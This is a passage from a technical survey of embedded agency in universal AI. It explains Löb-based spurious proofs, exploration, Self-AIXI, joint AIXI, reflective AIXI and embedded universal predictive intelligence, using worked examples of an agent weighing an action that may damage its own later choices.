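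2. The world then outputs 5, so the first half of φ is true.
3. The agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true. The second half of φ is therefore true as well.
4. A proof of φ would thus make φ true, and the agent's theory can prove this. By Löb's theorem, the theory therefore proves φ.

The agent finds the proof and takes the $5. Löb's theorem prevented a planner from trusting its successor's proofs, but here it gives the agent a valid proof that leads to a bad choice. More thinking doesn't help, because φ is true. The agent never takes the $10, so it never observes the result of doing so.

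The result depends partly on the order of the search. Demski and Garrabrant also consider an agent that looks for short proofs first and acts on whatever it finds. In this simple world it takes the $10, because the proof that each bill is worth its face value is very short. But replacing U with a program that behaves identically and is harder to analyze makes that proof long, while the misleading one stays short.

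An agent that was somewhat uncertain about its own action would avoid dividing by zero when evaluating an option it won't take, but its estimates could still be unreasonable. Suppose a robot almost always takes the left path, which is worth 5. The right path is worth 10 to a healthy robot and 0 to a damaged one. The robot believes it would go right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. It therefore expects to get 0 if it goes right, so it goes left and never learns that it could have gone right safely.

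Here the damage causes the action, so a healthy robot that decides to go right loses nothing. In the prize example, the action causes the damage, and the planner should count the loss. The conditional probability of damage given the action can be the same in both cases, so the planner can't distinguish them using that probability alone.

Occasional random actions can correct such estimates. If the robot went right at random on 1% of its trips, it would usually be healthy when it did so and would learn that the path is worth 10. Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent must not be able to predict when it will explore, or it might treat exploration as a special case and learn nothing about its ordinary choices. One way to prevent such predictions is to have the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do.

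Exploration still gives the wrong answer when others respond to the agent's policy. In one example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A single random theft might go unpunished because the interviewer couldn't have predicted it, but a policy of stealing would cost the agent the job.

### Self-AIXI

In 2023, Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, defined a variant of AIXI that learns to predict its own actions. They call it Self-AIXI. Like AIXI, it has a mixture ξ of possible environments. It also has a mixture ζ of policies that it might be following:

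ζ(a | h) = Σ over π of ω(π | h) · π(a | h)

Here ω(π | h) is the weight of policy π after history h. Whenever the agent acts, it multiplies each policy's weight by the probability the policy assigned to that action, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1.

To choose an action, Self-AIXI maximizes

Q(h, a) = Σ over π of ω(π | h) · Σ over ν of w(ν | h) · Q(π, ν, h, a)

where w(ν | h) is the weight of environment ν, and Q(π, ν, h, a) is the value of taking action a in that environment and following policy π from then on. AIXI's formula has a maximum at every later step, but this one has a maximum only over the present action. The policy mixture predicts the later actions, and the agent's present environment model and rewards score them. This is sophisticated recursion, except that the agent learns what its later self will do instead of calculating it from that self's model and goals.

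Although the agent plans only one step ahead, the values it uses include everything it expects to do afterwards. The action it chooses is, by its own estimates, at least as good as what ζ would have done. The mixture then learns from this action, so the agent expects better behavior from itself and can improve on that too. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes the same process for an agent that plans k steps ahead. Once the agent has learned to expect k-step planning from its later self, adding k steps of its own gives it an effective horizon of 2k, and the horizon keeps growing.

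Catt and colleagues present this mainly as a way to save computation. AIXI searches through possible futures and discards the results when the next percept arrives. Self-AIXI stores the results of earlier decisions in its policy mixture and reuses them.

### Damage as a hypothesis about one's own policy

Self-AIXI can represent the thought "after this action, I will choose badly". In the prize example, one policy in its mixture always follows the signal. Another follows the signal unless the history contains the damaging action, in which case it always picks left. If the second policy has weight q, the damaging action is worth

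1 + 9(1 − q) + 5q = 10 − 4q

The same formula applies to AIXI when it assigns probability q to an environment that overrides its commands. But AIXI learns nothing about q from its own bad choices, whereas Self-AIXI treats its own bad choices as evidence about its policy.

Suppose q starts at 10% and these are the only two policies in the mixture. The agent values the damaging action at 9.6 and staying intact at 9, so it damages itself. If the signal then points left, both policies predict the same pick and q stays at 10%. If the signal points right, the damaged agent picks left anyway, which was impossible under the first policy, so all the weight moves to the second. After a repair, the agent values the damaging action at 6 and refuses it.

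One revealing mistake is enough here because the example has only two policies. With a larger mixture, other policies would also explain the mistake, such as one that picks left every third time. As with hardened AIXI, the agent also learns too late if the first damage is permanent.

The agent would refuse the first time only if it started with q above 25% or learned about damage in some other way. Milder shocks in its past could help if they led it to give enough weight to a short program that links shocks to bad choices.

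Watching other robots is of limited help because it changes the weights of environments, while only the agent's own actions change the weights of its policies. The mixture may contain a policy that behaves after a shock as other robots did, since a policy can read the whole history. But seeing other robots fail doesn't make this policy more probable, so it can guide the agent only if it already has enough weight.

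### What the convergence theorem assumes

The main theorem about Self-AIXI is that it eventually performs as well as AIXI. Averaged over the histories Self-AIXI produces in the true environment, the difference between the best value attainable according to ξ and the value of Self-AIXI's policy goes to 0 over time. With a further condition on how well ξ predicts what would happen under AIXI's policy, the two agents' true values also converge.

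The theorem requires the true environment to be in one mixture and Self-AIXI's own policy to be in the other. Catt and colleagues left the search for policy classes that meet the second requirement to later work. A designer can't simply add the missing policy to the mixture, because the agent's policy depends on the mixture. Adding a policy changes the agent's predictions and may change its actions, in which case the agent no longer follows the added policy. Reflective oracles avoid this circularity by letting a program answer questions about a class of programs that includes itself.

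Catt and colleagues also assume that the agent is "sensible off-policy". Let Δ be the value that the agent expects to lose, compared with optimal behavior, from a given point onward. After whichever action would make the expected Δ largest, it may be at most 1 + α times as large on average as after the action the agent actually takes, where 1 + α is less than 1/γ. With γ = 0.9, this allows a difference of about 11%. If the agent could also improve its value by less than β on average by changing only its present action, its total loss is less than

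β / (1 − γ(1 + α))

For example, with β = 0.001 and α = 0.05, the loss is less than 0.018 on a scale where the highest value is 1. Catt and colleagues conjecture that Self-AIXI meets this condition except in exotic cases, but they don't prove it.

Wyeth objects that the condition comes close to assuming the conclusion. In his counterexample, an agent on an island wants to reach another island. It swims well, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose staying is worth 5, arriving is worth 10 and drowning is worth 0. If the agent thinks it would sink with probability 0.6, jumping in is worth 4, so it stays and never finds out that it would swim. It expects to lose 6 through its own bad choices after jumping and nothing after staying, which is far outside the permitted 11%.

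The doubt can arise from the calculation itself. Wyeth notes that the paper is inconsistent about whether the agent updates its policy weights on the action it is considering, though he thinks this update was intended. Suppose the agent is 95% sure that its policy is to stay on land, but to swim if it ever finds itself in the water, and 5% sure that its policy is to jump in and sink. Without the update, jumping is worth 9.5. With the update, jumping rules out the first policy and leaves only the one that sinks, so its value is 0. The robot that avoids the right path makes the same mistake.

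AIXI would jump in and swim because it assumes that its later choices will be optimal. For the same reason, it keeps returning to radioactive rooms where its commands go wrong. Wyeth thinks some such trade-off may be inherent, since an agent that can learn to distrust its later self may also distrust it without cause.

The theorem assumes that every action comes from Self-AIXI's policy, so it doesn't cover the prize example, where a broken machine makes the picks after the damage. Convergence to AIXI would not be desirable there anyway, because AIXI's formula gives the damaging action a value of 10.

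### Small experiments

Catt and colleagues also compared two agents that approximate AIXI in a small experiment. Both agents learn a model of the environment by context tree weighting, which efficiently mixes many models that predict each symbol from the symbols just before it. Both estimate the values of actions by Monte Carlo tree search, which explores a tree of possible futures and extends each branch with a simulated sequence of moves. The standard agent picks these simulated moves at random, while the self-predicting agent uses a learned model of its own behavior.

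Each agent played five small games for 10,000 steps, with 500 simulations per decision. Their average rewards over the last 2,000 steps were:

| Game | Random simulated moves | Self-predicted moves |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese Maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4×4 Grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Kuhn Poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |

Catt and colleagues judge that self-prediction improved results in the first three and made no significant difference in the other two. They ran each agent only once per game, so the results don't show how much luck contributed. The standard agent can also reach optimal performance with more data and computation.

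The experiment shows that simulating one's own likely moves can be more useful than simulating random ones. It doesn't test whether an agent can predict a change in itself, because nothing in these games affects how the agents make decisions. Both agents still search for good actions in the near future and use the simulated moves only beyond that. An agent built this way could miss damage to itself that takes effect in the near future, because its search assumes it will take the best action it finds, which it might not do once damaged.

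### One distribution for actions and percepts

Self-AIXI learns about itself and its environment separately. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* examines a more direct way to model the agent as part of its world, in which a single mixture predicts the whole sequence of actions and percepts as though one program had produced both. Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting agent joint AIXI.

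In this design, the agent treats each action it considers as evidence about the world, an approach called evidential decision theory. Suppose it gives equal weight to two hypotheses. In world 1, agents like it go left 90% of the time and always receive a reward of 1. In world 2, they go left 30% of the time and receive nothing. If the agent goes left, the probability of world 1 becomes 0.45/(0.45 + 0.15) = 0.75. If it goes right, the probability becomes 0.05/(0.05 + 0.35) = 0.125. The agent therefore prefers to go left, although its action has no effect on the reward in either world.

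Joint AIXI predicts its own actions but doesn't use those predictions to plan. It takes the maximum over actions at every later step, as AIXI does, so it still values the damaging action at 10. A self-model helps an agent account for damage only if the planner uses the self-model's predictions for later actions instead of taking the maximum.

Joint AIXI can also fail to learn a trivial environment. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, the agent chooses 0 or 1 at each step and gets the number it chose as its reward. They show that for some sequences of actions, the mixture keeps falling short of certainty about the next reward, however many times the reward has matched the action.

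AIXI's mixture can't fail like this. If a program that copies the action takes 10 bits, AIXI assigns a probability of at least 1/1,024 to a run of correct rewards of any length. It can therefore give the correct reward a probability well below 1 only a limited number of times. The corresponding probability for joint AIXI goes to 0. For example, if joint AIXI gave the correct reward a probability of 0.9 on 50 occasions and 1 on all others, the probability of the whole run would be about 0.5%.

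The failure comes from action sequences that no program can generate. Because of them, no single hypothesis explains the whole history, even though the other half of it is easy to predict. Wyeth and Hutter consider such sequences because joint AIXI's own actions are too hard for its hypotheses to compute. They couldn't find useful guarantees about those actions, so they assume the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them.

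Normalization, a simple correction, fixes part of the problem. It removes the probability that the sequence stops and rescales the others to add up to 1. If the mixture gives the correct reward 0.6, the wrong one 0.001 and stopping 0.399, normalization raises the correct reward's probability to 0.6/0.601, or about 99.8%. With normalization, joint AIXI's predictions converge to the truth in every deterministic environment its hypotheses cover, whatever actions the adversary picks, as long as the percepts don't stop. So the uncorrected mixture's error in the copying example was almost entirely that it assigned too much probability to the sequence ending.

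Wyeth and Hutter doubt that the repair extends to environments that involve chance, but this is an open problem. They also do not know whether joint AIXI would ever harm itself in this way. The adversary's sequences exist, but joint AIXI chooses its own actions and might never produce one of them. No theorem establishes whether it learns to behave well in ordinary environments.

### Reflective and self-reflective AIXI

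Reflective AIXI avoids these difficulties because, with a reflective oracle, the agent is one of the programs it considers. Its own actions are no harder to compute than the worlds it considers, so Wyeth and Hutter see no reason to treat those actions as adversarial.

This doesn't make the agent expect changes in itself, because its values assume that its later choices will be optimal. Wyeth explains that an agent can justify this assumption if it knows which policy it will follow and that this policy always takes the highest-value action. Its values then satisfy the Bellman equations, so choosing the best action at each step also gives the best overall plan. But an accident that changes the policy makes the assumption false.

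Wyeth's self-reflective AIXI relaxes the assumption. It uses one mixture of oracle programs to predict both actions and percepts, and like Self-AIXI it maximizes only over its present action. This is consistent with Spohn's view of deliberation, because the agent predicts its later actions while leaving the present one open.

In the nuclear cleanup example, self-reflective AIXI can learn from its history that its actions in certain rooms often go wrong. It then expects them to go wrong there again, so it stays out. Unlike hardened AIXI, it doesn't have to reconstruct its intended actions.

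Wyeth's argument requires the environment, the agent's policy and the corruption all to be programs that can run with access to the oracle. The corruption must also leave every action at least some fixed chance of happening, so that the agent explores without having to choose to. Under these conditions, the agent's estimate of each action's value approaches the true value given the corruption.

Unlike hardened AIXI, self-reflective AIXI doesn't learn to compensate for a fault that always swaps "left" and "right". When "right" is the better action, it picks "right", because its formula evaluates the action that reaches the world and is based on the assumption that the agent controls its present choice. Wyeth considers this reasonable for a theory of which action an agent should want.

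He also tried to show that such an agent is close to optimal if it is nearly certain that it will keep following its own policy. He has since marked the proof as broken and doubts that the theorem is true as stated. The gap in the proof is that the agent may underestimate the values of actions it wouldn't take. The island example suggests why near-certainty isn't enough, since an agent that is 99% sure it will follow a good policy loses that assurance when it considers an action the policy would never choose.

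A self-reflective agent might also read its own source code and become almost certain of its next action. The oracle-based mixture never assigns probability 0 to any finite history, so the agent won't have to divide by zero. Researchers still don't know what happens to its estimates as the probability of an action gets very small.

### Universes that contain the agent

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* gives a general framework for agents that predict their actions and percepts together. Its hypotheses are "universes", each of which describes the agent and its environment as one process. A mixture ρ of universes gives the agent two kinds of prediction:

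- ρ(a | h) is the self-model, which predicts its next action.
- ρ(e | h, a) is the environment model, which predicts the next percept after an action.

Both come from the same weights, which the agent updates on its actions as well as its percepts, so evidence about other machines can change what it expects of itself. In a version of the prize example with two possible universes, the damaging action ruins the judgment of any robot that takes it in the first universe and is harmless in the second. The agent gives the first universe a probability of 10%. It then watches another robot take the action and pick left when the signal points right. This is certain in the first universe and has a probability of 10% in the second, so the probability of the first rises to 0.1/(0.1 + 0.09), or about 53%. The damaging action is now worth 10 − 4 × 0.53 = 7.9, and the agent refuses it even though it has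 never been damaged itself.

Self-AIXI would not change its policy weights after seeing this. Starting from the same 10%, it would still value the action at 9.6 and take it.

A preference for simple hypotheses encourages an agent to connect its beliefs about itself with its beliefs about the world. If the agent and another machine share a long subroutine, a description of a universe containing both needs to include that subroutine only once. For example, if the agent's program and the other machine each take 1,000 bits to describe and are nearly identical, describing both may take little more than 1,000 bits instead of 2,000. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves that a prior of AIXI's kind always connects an agent's beliefs about its policy with its beliefs about its environment, and that the connection is arbitrarily strong for some pairs of policy and environment. The theorem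 doesn't show that the prior will connect the right features, such as a magnet's effect on both machines' circuits.

Wyeth found that separate and joint mixtures can differ only by a limited amount when both use reflective oracles. The separate mixtures then include the joint mixture's own rules for predicting actions and percepts among their hypotheses. If each of these rules has a starting weight of 2⁻²⁰, the separate mixtures give every history at least 2⁻⁴⁰ times the probability that the joint mixture gives it, so the joint mixture's advantage never exceeds 40 bits of evidence in total. This is small in the long run, but an agent might not receive that much evidence before its first irreversible accident.

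The framework has two ways to plan. In the "embedded best response", the agent ignores its self-model and looks for the best policy under its environment model, which gives the damaging action a value of 10. The one-step planner uses its self-model to predict every later action, as Self-AIXI does, and gives the damaging action a value of 10 − 4q.

Planning further ahead makes the second method worse at this task. A k-step planner takes the maximum over its next k actions and uses the self-model only after that. In the prize example, a two-step planner would assume the best later pick instead of using the self-model to predict it, so it would again value the damaging action at 10. Longer search helps when the later self will make the choices that the search finds, but it hides a fault that takes effect within those k steps.

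The agent's predictions of both actions and percepts converge to the true probabilities if the mixture gives some weight to the universe the agent is really in. That universe includes the agent, so it depends on the agent's mixture and planning method. Changing the starting weights may therefore change how the agent acts, and thus which universe the mixture has to contain. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* solves this circularity with either reflective oracles or a new construction, the Reflective Universal Inductor, a predictor that the programs among its own hypotheses can query.

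Convergence applies to the history that actually happens. Without further assumptions, it doesn't guarantee correct estimates for actions the agent never takes. An agent on the island could predict perfectly that it will stay there but still be wrong about what it would do in the water.

### Changes to the predictor

Some of these agents can use a forecast of their own bad choices and others can't. They also differ in what they can learn to make such a forecast from. In the table, q is the probability that the damaging action will make the agent always pick left. The values of 10 exclude hypotheses in which the environment overrides the agent's commands.

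| Agent | How it fills in its later actions | Value of the damaging action | Evidence that can change q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint AIXI | Best available | 10 | Not used |
| Reflective AIXI | Best available | 10 | Not used |
| Embedded best response | Best available | 10 | Not used |
| Self-AIXI | Learned policy mixture | 10 − 4q | Mainly its own actions |
| Self-reflective AIXI | Learned joint mixture | 10 − 4q | Its actions and percepts |
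| One-step embedded planner | Learned joint mixture | 10 − 4q | Its actions and percepts |

The last three can represent damage to the predictor as well as to the actions, but only through the damage's effect on behavior. A hypothesis about the agent's policy can be any program in the class, including one that plans well until a certain event and then plans with a ruined model. As in the 2016 model, a planner needs only to forecast the later choices correctly to evaluate the damage.

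A hypothesis can also involve chance, so the damage doesn't have to leave a trace in the history. The agent might assign a 5% probability that a cosmic ray has struck it without its noticing, and raise this probability when it sees itself make strange choices.

None of the formulas represents the possibility that an accident might change the agent's later probabilities. The convergence theorems concern a mixture that Bayes' rule updates exactly at every step, so, like the theorem about logical inductors, they don't cover a machine whose stored numbers have been corrupted by radiation. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explicitly excludes policies that the agent or its environment modifies, although the universes it defines are general enough to describe the resulting behavior.

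Upgrades are a further problem because the idealized agents already have unlimited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter regard this as reflective AIXI's main limitation and say it is unclear how the agent would treat its own improvement. Wyeth considers reflective oracles a reasonable model of agents that reason about others no more intelligent than themselves, but an upgraded agent would be more intelligent than the one reasoning about it.
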